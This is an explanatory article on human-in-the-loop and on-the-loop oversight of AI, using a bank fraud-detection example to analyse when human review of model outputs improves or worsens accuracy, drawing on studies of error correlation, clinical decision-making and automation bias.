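# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight of AI, and whether human-AI teams are more robust

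## What it means to keep a person in or on the loop

Human oversight is the usual safeguard against mistakes by artificial intelligence (AI). When a bank's software flags an honest payment as fraud, or a coding assistant is about to delete the wrong file, a person is there to catch the error before it does damage. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) define oversight as the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does.

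Human oversight of AI usually takes one of two forms. With a person *in the loop*, the system waits for that person to approve, change or reject each decision before anything takes effect. With a person *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop or correct it. If nobody can step in, people are *out of the loop*. The overseer is whoever approves or watches, whether their job title is operator, reviewer, safety driver or something else.

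The overseer and the AI system form a human-AI team because they produce one decision together. Adding an overseer may not improve that decision, since the overseer can change a right answer to a wrong one or approve a wrong answer. We have to measure whether the team is more accurate than either member alone, and whether it holds up when the AI gets worse.

### One payment, three arrangements

Suppose a customer buys a 1,900-euro laptop late on a Friday, in a shop she has never used, and her bank's fraud model outputs "block". What happens next depends on where in the process the bank has put its analyst.

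| | Who acts first | If the analyst does nothing | How long the analyst has |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The model recommends a block, and the bank holds the payment | The payment stays on hold | As long as the bank is willing to keep the customer waiting |
| On the loop | The model blocks the payment, and an alert appears on the analyst's screen | The block stands | Until the block has done its harm, perhaps the few minutes before the customer gives up and leaves |
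| Out of the loop | The model blocks the payment | The block stands, and no analyst ever had the case | No time at all |

The two kinds of oversight differ most clearly when the person does nothing, because a machine with a person in the loop waits, while one with a person on the loop carries on. *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes the same distinction for autonomous weapons. In its terms, a semi-autonomous machine stops until a person acts, a supervised one carries on unless a person intervenes, and a fully autonomous one leaves no way to intervene.

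Asking about silence also exposes arrangements that carry the wrong label. Say the bank has a backlog and adds a rule: any recommendation that nobody has answered after two hours takes effect. The screen looks the same as before, with the same two buttons for approve and reject. But the model's block now goes through unless somebody objects, so the analyst has moved from in the loop to on the loop, quite possibly without anyone at the bank noticing. (A rule that *released* the payment after two hours would leave her in the loop, since the model's output still needs her approval.)

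The two defaults fail differently when the overseer is ill, overloaded or asleep. With a person in the loop, the queue of cases grows and honest customers have to wait, which harms them but is easy to notice. With a person on the loop, wrong blocks take effect as fast as the system makes them, and there is no growing queue from which anyone could notice the problem.

Either label can lose its meaning when the person has too little time to act. The C-RAM is an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. The robotics writer Peter W. Singer, whom Human Rights Watch quotes in *Losing Humanity* (2012), observed that its operator has only a veto and half a second to use it, so the human part lies mainly in the initial programming. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision is so limited that the person on the loop is effectively out of it.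 A person in the loop can also end up effectively out of it by approving everything unread. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it.

In the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen use a famous case to show how little time automated systems can leave for human judgment. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of nuclear attack to be a malfunction. He had 30 minutes, they write, whereas automated systems now decide in milliseconds. The comparison is a little unfair, since plenty of AI decisions, such as those about a loan or a non-urgent scan, can wait an afternoon. It does apply where the machine was brought in for its speed, because that same speed reduces the time a person has to intervene.

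### Where the terms come from

The loop was originally a feedback loop. A controller measures a result, compares it with the goal, makes a correction and measures again, as a thermostat does with room temperature. A pilot who corrects for a gust of wind acts as the controller in such a loop. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the phrase "in the loop" back at least to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, in which M. J. Pedelty sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without.

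That division worked when a person either steered or didn't, but it fitted less well once a computer could steer for a while and then hand back control. Engineers called the new arrangement supervisory control, and it is essentially what we now call oversight on the loop. A device with its own sensors and computer makes decisions for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and occasionally reprograms it or takes direct control. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied this arrangement for remotely operated undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The operator of such an arm might set it to take a nut off a bolt, watch it turn and pull, and grab the control stick if something went wrong.

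The same work introduced the field's best-known scale, which has ten levels of automation. At level one the person does the job alone. On the next few levels the computer offers options, then recommends one. At level five it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level six it tells the person what it is going to do in time for them to stop it. At higher levels it acts first and reports afterwards, and at level ten it decides both whether to act and whether to tell anyone. In today's terms, the border between in and on the loop falls between levels five and six. "On the loop" therefore covers both an analyst who is warned before the system blocks something and one who can only undo the block afterwards.

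A single ladder also wrongly implies that every step up in automation takes some control away from the person. The bank's model can score every payment unaided while the fraud manager gains finer control than she had before over which payments the bank stops. But automation did change the work itself. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs in which operators had great responsibility and hardly anything to do.

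The three-way split into in, on and out of the loop reached a wide public through the debate on weapons. Human Rights Watch, working with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, applied it to robots that select targets and deliver force. With a human in the loop, the robot does so only on a human command. With a human on the loop, an operator can override it, and with a human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. Human Rights Watch wrote that robotic weapons "are often divided" this way, and quoted a US Air Force forecast that people would increasingly move from in the loop to on it. Other vocabularies group weapons differently. The Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons that a person supervises as well as those that nobody does, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out five months later.

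Machine learning added another meaning. Mitchell and colleagues find three lineages in the phrase as people now use it for AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps by themselves. In the aviation lineage, the user must prevent unintended harm, and in the weapons lineage, the user authorises consequential actions. In the machine-learning lineage, the user's interactions become material for further training. This last user may have no part in the system's later decisions. Someone who labelled old transactions last spring to train the fraud model, for example, has no say in the decision about Friday's laptop. Yet Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* covers systems in which people "provide guidance, correct errors, or make final decisions". Under a definition that wide, a vendor can truthfully advertise a human in the loop for a product whose outputs nobody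 checks.

### Which loop?

Even when two people use the same strict definitions, they can disagree about whether a person is in or on the loop of a given system, because they have different loops in mind.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, uses adaptive cruise control to show that whether a person is in or on the loop depends on what the loop includes. The feature slows a car when the one ahead gets close. If the loop is driving the car, including steering and choosing to switch the feature on, the driver is in it. If the loop is only managing speed and distance, the driver is on it, because he or she merely monitors. A training card for British defence projects, *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, makes the same point with an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot is in the loop for the launch, because he or she identifies a hostile aircraft and fires,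 but out of the loop for the guidance, because the missile then finds the target with its own radar and works out how to hit it.

The bank has at least three such loops. Its fraud manager approves every change to the score threshold above which the model blocks a payment, so a person is in the loop for that setting. The analyst is on the loop for individual blocks. Nobody can intervene while the model computes the score itself from the customer's history, because that takes a fraction of a second. The bank could truthfully say "We keep a human in the loop," but the customer with the laptop would not learn from that which decisions a person oversees.

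CNAS's sensible remedy was to ask the question task by task. A self-driving car may choose its lane and even its route, while a person presumably still chooses the destination. The machine's intelligence doesn't settle the question, since a very capable system can have a person in the loop and a very simple one can have nobody. A land mine and a toaster are about equally simple, but they perform different tasks. Some writers have added more prepositions instead. The British card lists people over the loop (with strategic oversight but little detailed control), beside it (working in partnership with the system) and after it (reviewing what it did). These distinctions are useful, but anyone using them still has to specify which decision they apply to.

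DiNapoli goes further and wants the US Department of Defense to replace the loop with "meaningful human control". He objects partly to the term's ambiguity, which mostly goes away once people specify the decision and what happens if the overseer doesn't respond. His other objections are harder to answer. The label sets no standard for the quality of the person's involvement, so an overseer who clicks through a case is as much "in the loop" as one who understands it. It also draws attention away from choices that people make earlier, in design and testing. Leins and Kaspersen, writing for the Carnegie Council, argue that the loop is the whole system, including sensors, data and code, and that no single human can oversee all of it. They are probably right about the whole system, but that seems a better reason to give overseers a narrow task they can do than to give up on them.

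### Scoring the team

Results partly reflect how good the human involvement is. In a made-up example, Team A and Team B are equally skilled groups of analysts who use the same model in different ways. Their scores are the number of right decisions per 100 flagged payments, in an ordinary month and in a month when a faulty data feed garbles the model's input. The analysts work from the original records, which the fault doesn't affect.

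| | Ordinary month | Month with the faulty feed |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 80 | 80 |
| AI alone | 90 | 60 |
| Team A | 86 | 77 |
| Team B | 93 | 67 |

In the ordinary month, Team A beats the analyst alone by six. This is *augmentation*, which means the team does better than the person would without the AI. *Synergy*, which many papers call complementarity, requires the team to beat both the person alone and the AI alone. Team B, at 93, meets this standard, but Team A does not because it loses to the AI alone by four.

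The relevant comparison depends on what the bank is deciding. If it has analysts and is considering giving them the model, Team A's 86 right decisions per hundred are an improvement on the 80 that analysts get alone. But if it has the model and is deciding whether to keep people checking it, the bank pays salaries and gets four fewer right decisions per hundred than the model's 90. Both descriptions of Team A are correct, but a headline that the AI "improved human performance" covers only the comparison with analysts alone.

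The second month tests *robustness*, which is how much of the team's accuracy remains when the AI malfunctions or meets unfamiliar cases. Team A keeps 77 of its 86 points, about 90%. Team B keeps 67 of 93, or 72%. Perhaps the analysts in Team B had learned to step in on the one kind of payment that the model usually gets wrong and to accept its answers on the rest. That habit would produce the 93 but leave the new errors unchecked. So synergy under normal conditions doesn't guarantee robustness. Both teams now do worse than analysts who had never seen the model.

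Robustness alone doesn't make a team good either. A team that ignored the AI would keep 100% of its accuracy but never be more than 80% accurate, so both its accuracy and the share it keeps matter. Missing a fraudulent payment and blocking an honest customer's laptop purchase also count equally in the scores, although no bank would consider them equal.

### What oversight is for besides accuracy

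A bank might keep Team A even though the model alone scores higher. Mitchell and colleagues list preventing harm, putting ethical priorities into practice and complying with the law among the goals people have for oversight, and the EU's AI Act requires oversight for high-risk systems. Three purposes in particular can't be measured just by counting right answers.

Keeping a person in the loop is partly about responsibility. DiNapoli thinks much of the loop's appeal is the comfort of knowing that humans are ultimately accountable. Human Rights Watch considered whether the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot could be blamed if a fully autonomous weapon killed unlawfully, and found all four answers unsatisfactory. When an analyst signs off on a block, the customer and the regulator have someone to ask about it. But holding her responsible is fair only if she had the time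 and information to decide otherwise. A person with only half a second to veto a decision can be blamed for it even though she didn't really make it.

People also need a way to contest a decision. The customer may have moved to the city last week and broken her old laptop in the move, an explanation the model has no field for. Somebody has to be able to hear this and reverse the block. Because an appeal happens after the block, a bank can offer one even if nobody was in or on the loop when the payment was blocked. A bank can also have an analyst approve every block beforehand and still give customers no chance to object, if the analyst never hears from them.

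The third purpose is to be able to stop the system, not only correct its outputs. When the data feed breaks on Friday night, releasing payments one at a time is hopeless, and someone has to switch the model off. CNAS noted that the operators of supervised defensive weapons have physical access to them and can disable them by hand if they stop responding to software commands. Authority matters as much as access. Leins and Kaspersen write for the Carnegie Council that Petrov had the power to override the system, and they wonder whether someone in his position today would have it. At the bank, the question is whether the analyst on the Friday shift may turn the model off herself or has to wait for a manager on Monday.

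## When two imperfect judges do better than one

A bank can use three numbers to work out whether having an analyst review its fraud model's outputs leads to fewer wrong decisions. The model's error rate, e, is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The correction rate, c, is the share of those errors that the analyst corrects. The wrong-override rate, f, is the share of the model's correct outputs that she changes into errors.

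### The break-even point

After a review, some of the model's errors remain because the analyst missed them, and she has introduced some errors of her own. Together they make up the team's error rate:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The review helps only if she repairs more decisions than she spoils, which means that e·c has to exceed (1 − e)·f.

Suppose a bank employee reviews a model's decisions on flagged payments. She corrects half of the model's errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct decisions. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, 1,000 payments contain 100 errors, of which she fixes 50. She also spoils 27 of the 900 correct decisions. That leaves 77 errors, so the error rate falls from 10% to 7.7%. If the bank then buys a model that is wrong only 2% of the time, she fixes 10 of the 20 errors but spoils about 29 of the 980 correct decisions, and the error rate rises from 2% to 3.9%.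 She works as well as before, but the bank would now make about half as many errors without her. Her review reduces errors only when the model's error rate is above f/(c + f), where c is the share of errors she corrects and f is the share of correct decisions she wrongly overrides. Here that threshold is about 5.7%.

So the same reviewer can help a weak AI and harm a strong one. In the earlier example, Team A's analysts did worse than the model in the ordinary month and better than it in the month with the faulty feed. A better model leaves the analyst fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs that she might wrongly override. If she catches half the errors of a model that is wrong 1% of the time, she improves on it only if she wrongly overrides fewer than about one in 200 correct outputs. If the model is wrong 0.1% of the time, the limit is about one in 2,000.

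Like the earlier scores, the formula gives every mistake equal weight. If each error she fixes would have cost five times as much as each one she introduces, her break-even point drops from 5.7% to about 1.2%. The formula also treats c and f as fixed, but both can change when the model changes. A better model may make only subtle errors, which are harder to catch, and an analyst who has seen it succeed for months may look less carefully. The bank therefore has to measure both rates again with the new model.

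### When both are wrong

Diligence alone doesn't determine the correction rate. If a payment fools the analyst as well as the model, she will approve the model's mistake however long she looks at it. How often this happens depends on the error correlation, which is how far the two tend to be wrong on the same cases. It is 0 if their errors are independent and, for two equally accurate judges, 1 if they always fail together. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the standard formula for the share of cases that both get wrong, where h is the person's error rate, e is the AI's and ρ is the error correlation:

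h·e + ρ·√(h(1 − h)·e(1 − e))

For two judges who are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no decisions, it works out as follows.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Exactly one wrong | Best possible result from choosing between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

The last column is the *oracle limit*, the accuracy of an imaginary chooser who always picks the right answer when the analyst and the model disagree. This chooser still gets a case wrong when both of them do. The limit also restricts the correction rate. At a correlation of 0.5, the analyst is wrong about 5.5 of the model's 10 errors per hundred cases, so she can correct at most 45% of them. The reviewer who catches half could do so here only by sometimes rejecting an answer on which she and the model had agreed.

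*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proves that no rule that only picks one of the available answers can beat this limit, however many people and AI systems take part. Ferrario also uses the limit as the benchmark for complementarity, so a team that only chooses between answers can never achieve it. This is much stricter than the usual definition, which compares only averages. Team B met the usual definition but would fail Ferrario's. The oracle limit is a useful ceiling, but it seems an odd standard for a real team to have to beat.

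Numerical estimates can avoid this problem because they can be averaged. If the analyst's estimate of the likely loss from a fraud is 800 euros, the model's is 1,200 and the true figure is 1,000, the average is exactly right. Averaging doesn't work when the bank must either block or release a payment, because there is no option in between.

### Knowing whom to believe

The oracle limit shows how much a team could gain, but the team gains only if someone can tell which judge to believe when the two disagree. Two independent judges who are each 90% accurate are both right on 81 cases in every hundred and disagree on 18. Tossing a coin settles nine of those 18 correctly on average, so the team is 90% accurate, the same as either judge alone. To reach 93%, it has to settle 12 of the 18 correctly.

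It is harder for two judges to do better than one when one of them is more accurate. Suppose the bank's analysts are 80% accurate, its model is 90% accurate, and their errors are independent. In a hundred payments, analyst and model are both right on 72 and both wrong on two. In the remaining 26, the model is right 18 times and the analyst eight. If the analyst settles 60% of these disagreements correctly, which is better than chance, the team gets about 88 payments right, fewer than the model alone. She would have to settle 21 of the 26 correctly to reach Team B's 93, but only 14 to reach Team A's 86.

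Doing better than an unaided person is much easier, since someone with a more accurate AI can accept everything it recommends. According to *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, many studies have found an improvement mainly because their AI was more accurate than the person, which raises the question of why a person was involved at all, apart from ethical and legal reasons.

Past scores are of limited help with the case on the screen. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) stress that researchers can establish complementarity only once they know the right answers. The analyst doesn't know the right answer on Friday evening, so she needs a clue that is available then. The obvious one is how confident each judge is.

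### Why confidence alone gives no guarantee

Judges' confidence guarantees little, even when it is accurate. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers two or more judges who each give a probability that the answer is yes. Every judge is calibrated, so of the payments a judge rates as 70% likely to be fraud, 70% are fraud. A fixed rule then turns these probabilities into a yes or a no, for example by averaging them, taking a majority vote or following the most confident judge.

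Peng and his co-authors required only that the rule do at least as well as the *least* accurate judge in every possible situation. They proved that the only rules that meet this requirement are those that always follow the same judge, except when another judge is completely certain. (How the rule breaks ties at exactly 50% makes no difference to accuracy.) Any rule that really combines the judges will therefore do worse than all of them in some situation.

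Their proof includes a recipe for building such situations. For an analyst and a model whose probabilities the bank averages, it can produce these 24 payments:

| Payments | Truth | Analyst's probability of fraud | Model's probability of fraud | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Honest | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| 2 | Fraud | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| 7 | Fraud | 100% | 70% | 85% |
| 3 | Honest | 70% | 40% | 55% |
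| 2 | Fraud | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| 7 | Fraud | 70% | 100% | 85% |

Both judges are perfectly calibrated. For example, the analyst gives ten payments a 70% probability of fraud, and seven of them are fraudulent. If each judge blocks the payments they score above 50%, each makes five mistakes. If the bank blocks payments whose average score is above 50%, it makes six, because it blocks all the honest ones. Following the more confident judge leads to the same six mistakes. In this set, a payment that gets 40% from one judge and 70% from the other is always honest, but neither judge can tell that from their own score.

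Certainty is an exception because a calibrated judge who is 100% sure is right, whatever the other judge believes. If the analyst decides except when the model is certain, she makes three mistakes on these payments rather than five. Peng and colleagues suggest this as one workable division of labour, in which one party decides and the other overrides only obvious errors. The second party has to meet a high bar, though, since being 95% sure isn't enough.

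They find two other conditions under which combining judges has worked. The first is independence. Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, a majority vote is right more often than any single juror if the jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. But nobody can ensure that a person and an AI are independent. For example, a customer's first large purchase in a new city may well look suspicious to both. The second condition is a record of how the judges behave *together*. A bank that had kept one would notice that all six payments with scores of 40% and 70% were honest. It could release such payments in future and, in this simplified example, make no mistakes. Deferral, in which a rule decides which cases go to a person, can use such records too.

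The theorem is about guarantees, so a bank can't use it to estimate how likely its own team is to fail. It covers yes-or-no decisions scored by the number of mistakes. If the bank instead scored the judges' probabilities by their squared error, averaging them would never do worse than the worst judge. A real analyst may also know something that neither probability reflects, for example that the customer has just called to say she has moved.

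### How much correlation is too much?

Guo, Wu and Yiu try to work out how correlated two judges' errors can be before combining their judgments stops helping. They model each judge as receiving a noisy signal about the right answer and being more confident when the signal is strong. They argue that some rule using both judges' answers and confidence can beat the better judge when the error correlation is below a certain threshold, but not at or above it. For two equally accurate judges, they put this threshold at roughly the judges' own accuracy. In their example, two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time could gain from pooling their answers if their errors correlate at 0.40, but probably not at 0.80. The possible gain also depends on discrimination, which is how well each judge's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

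Guo and colleagues tested the threshold on 4,000 pairings of a person with an image-recognition model. Pairs below the threshold beat their better member by 4.2 percentage points on average. The others gained 0.3 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The direction of this result is believable, but the exact formulas are unreliable. The threshold formula is accurate only for judges who do little better than guessing, as noted in a footnote. For two judges who are 80% accurate, it gives a correlation of 3.2, which is impossible, while the accompanying explanation gives 0.8. The formula for the largest possible gain would raise the accuracy of two independent judges from 90% to more than 99.6%, which is above the oracle limit of 99%. Calculating directly from the underlying signal model, we get about 96.5% for the best way of pooling their evidence. So even ideal use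 of confidence misses a good part of the theoretical gain.

The bounds also apply only to combining answers the judges already have, so they don't cover a conversation in which a person and an AI arrive at a new answer. They don't cover a badly overconfident language model whose stated confidence hardly ever drops, either.

### Seven clinical studies

Real decisions give a better idea of how often people pick the right side. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reanalysed seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final diagnosis. They sorted the decisions by which of the three answers were right.

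They also proved when such a team achieves synergy, that is, when it beats both of its members. Assume that it never abandons an answer on which the person and the AI agree. It then needs to meet two conditions:

- *Human correction*: when the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right.
- *Algorithmic correction*: when the final decision sides with the AI against the person's first judgement, the person is wrong more often than right.

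Where the person and the AI agree, the team does exactly as well as each of them, so it can only outperform them where they disagree. The team beats the AI if the person's good overrides outnumber the bad ones (human correction), which is the break-even condition from before. It beats the person if the AI's advice leads the person to drop more wrong answers than right ones (algorithmic correction). When the AI is more accurate than the person, only human correction needs checking, because algorithmic correction follows from it. A more general version of the proof covers people who sometimes abandon an answer that both had given.

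The counts from the seven studies show how many of the AI's errors the doctors corrected and how many of its correct answers they changed to wrong ones.

| Study | AI errors put right | Correct AI answers spoiled | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 203 of 306 | 249 of 1,242 | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 72 of 252 | 102 of 588 | 59% | 70% | 66% |
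| Bleeding risk in colonoscopy videos | 414 of 852 | 702 of 4,297 | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 339 of 860 | 360 of 3,620 | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 546 of 869 | 360 of 3,467 | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions | 1,199 of 2,865 | 424 of 7,715 | 77% | 73% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 55 of 64 | 25 of 224 | 79% | 78% | 88% |

Doctors did better with the AI than without it in every study. But in the first four, they changed more of its answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, so the AI would have done better alone. The radiologists who read the knee scans corrected 66% of the AI's errors, more than the doctors in the colitis and colorectal studies did, but they also overrode 20% of its correct answers. At those rates, they would have improved the results of an AI that was wrong more than about 23% of the time, but this one was wrong 20% of the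 time.

The knee study also shows how little a high cap can be worth. The errors of radiologists and AI were almost uncorrelated, at about 0.04, so a perfect chooser would have been right 95% of the time. The radiologists reached 77%. In the colorectal study the correlation was about 0.36 and the cap only 87%, yet the team beat both its members. (Its doctors also managed something a mere chooser can't: they ended up right in 245 of the 1,371 cases where they and the AI had both been wrong.)

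Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the first four studies a "dominance trap". The AI was more accurate than the doctors in those four studies and less accurate in the remaining three, and they suggest that a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. But in their own counts, doctors held on to wrong answers far more often than they gave up correct ones. Radiologists reading knee scans gave up a correct reading when the AI was wrong in only 21 of 223 cases, but kept a wrong reading when the AI was right in 238 of 284. In the other three studies that fell short, doctors gave up about 15% of their correct answers to a wrong AI but kept around 60% of their wrong answers against a correct one. This stubbornness does more harm when the AI is strong, because most of the answers that doctors reject are then right.

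Seven studies are too few to settle the matter, and nobody designed them as a controlled test of the theory. Five used a simulated AI, and the impressive result for spinal X-rays comes from seven orthopaedists looking at 12 images.

### Merging two answers, or showing one to the other

In all seven studies, the doctors committed to a diagnosis before the AI could influence it. Combining judgments statistically keeps the judges apart even longer, because each answers alone and a formula merges the answers.

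In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat or oven, and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks sorted the same 4,800 images. A statistical model then learned from images with known answers how much weight to give each judge's confidence and which categories each tended to confuse. On new images with the mildest distortion, the combined answers of one person and one network were right 93.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% when the method of combining them ignored both confidence and typical confusions. With the heaviest distortion, the gap was wider: 74.8% compared with 63.6%.

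By complementarity, Steyvers and colleagues mean that a person and a network together beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. That is usually harder than beating one of each, because two people whose answers the model merged also beat one. Mixed pairs passed only when the person and the network were similarly accurate, and AlexNet, an older and weaker network, sometimes added less than a second person would have. Mixed pairs did well because their judgements overlapped less: the model's estimate of the correlation was about 0.4 for a person and a network, against roughly 0.7 for two people or two networks. (These figures describe underlying confidence, not errors, so they don't belong in the formula for joint errors above.)

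This success doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem. The merger had learned from cases with known answers how people and networks behave together, which is one of the conditions Peng and his co-authors identified.

An analyst who sees "block, 92%" before she has looked at the payment may not judge it independently. Suppose she and the model would each be 90% accurate, with independent errors, but she copies its answer in a random half of cases. Her accuracy stays at 90%, so it doesn't reveal the copying. But she and the model are now both wrong on 5.5% of payments rather than 1%, an error correlation of 0.5. The bank also no longer knows what she would have decided by herself, so it can't learn when to trust her over the model. Peng and colleagues note that the usual arrangement, in which a person sees an AI's probability and then decides, ensures neither independence nor knowledge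 of how the two behave together.

That doesn't mean the bank should merge the two scores. It might make fewer mistakes that way, but it would no longer have a person in the loop, because the analyst would only supply an input and a formula would decide.

### The lymph-node result of 2016

Wang, Khosla and colleagues (2016) also merged human and AI judgments in *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer*, an early source of the claim that people and AI make far fewer errors together. They reported that adding their system's predictions to a pathologist's diagnoses cut the human error rate by about 85%.

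The system had won a competition to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. It divided each microscope slide into small patches, estimated how likely each patch was to contain tumour, and used the map of these estimates to calculate a single probability for the slide. The competition's organisers also had a pathologist examine the 130 test slides independently. Wang and colleagues then combined the two sets of predictions, but they don't say whether they averaged them, gave one judge more weight, or fitted the weights to the same slides they used to measure the result. The pathologist did not reconsider any slides after seeing the AI's answers.

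The "error rate" is one minus the AUC, or area under the curve, rather than the share of slides misread. The AUC measures how well scores rank cases. If we pick one slide with cancer and one without at random, it is the chance that the one with cancer has the higher score, with ties counting as half. The system scored 0.925, the pathologist 0.966 and the two together 0.995. The error rate therefore fell from 3.4% for the pathologist alone to 0.5% for the two together, which is the 85% reduction. Turning these scores into diagnoses requires a cut-off, and the paper gives no count of wrong diagnoses at any cut-off.

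The improvement is still plausible. Wang and his co-authors attribute it to errors that "were not strongly correlated", though they give no figure for the correlation. Steyvers and his co-authors later found in their image experiment that adding a less accurate machine's judgment to a person's can improve on the person's alone. But the 2016 result depended on how good the AI was at the time. According to *Emerging Technologies for Real‐Time Intraoperative Margin Assessment in Future Breast‐Conserving Surgery*, the best system had reached an AUC of 0.994 without any pathologist by the end of the competition. That is almost the same as the 2016 combination's score, so a pathologist would have had very little to add.

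## Approving each output before it takes effect

A bank that requires an analyst to approve every block before it takes effect must also design her screen and queue, and decide what happens when she disagrees with the model. Those choices probably matter as much as her skill in determining how often she corrects the model's errors. They also affect how often she overrides the model when it is right, and a change that raises one rate often raises the other.

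### From the screen to the decision

The analyst begins with whatever the screen shows her. If it shows only the customer's name and "block, 92%", she can agree or guess. If it also shows the shop and the customer's earlier purchases, she may notice that a 1,900-euro laptop is unremarkable for someone who bought a 2,100-euro camera in March. More detail can also mislead her. A green tick beside "record complete" looks reassuring but has no bearing on whether the payment is fraudulent. (The bank could also make her commit to a judgement before it shows her the model's, which a later section takes up.)

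An analyst who sees only the records the model has already scored will tend to share its errors. Calling the customer gives her information the model never had. Such independent evidence is probably the best way to improve a review, because it can help her correct more of the model's errors without rejecting more of its correct blocks. But a call takes minutes, and an analyst with 40 seconds per case won't make one.

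The design of the interface also affects the analyst's decisions. Suppose pressing Enter approves the model's decision to block a payment, while "Reject" opens a form that requires a reason. An analyst with a long queue will tend to approve whenever she is unsure, so she will correct fewer errors. The bank could require a one-line reason for both answers, so that neither is less work. It could also make rejection easier than approval, but then she would release more payments that the model was right to block, which could easily do more harm than good if the model is accurate.

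Finally, she needs to be able to refuse without being punished for it. If her manager calls her in whenever a payment she released turns out to be fraudulent, but never when she lets a wrong block stand, she will soon learn to approve blocks. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, but also for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one. Sánchez supports a proposal that doctors record why they accepted or rejected the advice, giving a reason beyond the fact that the system produced it. Such a record would protect an honest refusal, although it adds time to each case.

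### How many reviewers a real check needs

A bank can calculate how many analysts it needs from three numbers:

reviewers = cases per hour × minutes per check ÷ minutes per hour that each reviewer spends on cases

Suppose the model flags 120 payments an hour for blocking, and a proper check takes six minutes on average, including the occasional phone call. That makes 720 minutes of work an hour. If each analyst spends 45 minutes of the hour on cases and the rest on breaks and handovers, the bank needs 16 analysts. On a Friday evening with twice as many flagged payments, it needs 32.

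Suppose it has four reviewers, who together have 180 minutes an hour for checking payments. Each hour, they can check 30 payments properly and leave another 90 in the queue, or spend 90 seconds on each and get through all 120.

The faster option can be worse than no review. Suppose a proper check catches half of the model's errors, a 90-second glance catches a fifth, and either way the analysts wrongly override 3% of correct outputs. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, then in 1,000 payments analysts who only glance will fix 20 errors and add 27. If they instead checked a random 250 payments properly and accepted the model's decision on the other 750, they would fix about 12 errors and add about 7. The bank would make fewer mistakes, but it could no longer claim that a person approves every block. It could do even better by choosing the 250 well, which a later section covers.

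Any organisation could do this simple arithmetic before promising human review. It is most likely to get the minutes per check wrong, because the obvious way to estimate them is to time existing reviewers, who may not be checking properly.

### Following wrong advice

Even with enough time, a reviewer may accept a wrong recommendation because a machine gave it, or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Automation bias produces both kinds of error.

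In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested the first kind on 27 radiologists. Each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image, they saw a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

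| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion.

The right-hand column is each group's correction rate. The wrong-override rate is 100% minus the middle column, so every group also departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions. Following every suggestion would have given 70% accuracy on the last 40 images. The inexperienced radiologists got about 62% right, the middle group 64% and the most experienced 71%. At the same two rates, the most experienced group would improve on an AI only if the AI was wrong more than about 28% of the time.

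These figures don't predict what happens in a clinic. The AI was fictitious, and Sánchez points out that its suggestions were wrong 12 times in 40, far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion once a month might be less alert to it than those in the experiment, or it might stand out more. The experiment also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, rather than with no suggestions, so some of the gap may come from right suggestions helping the radiologists.

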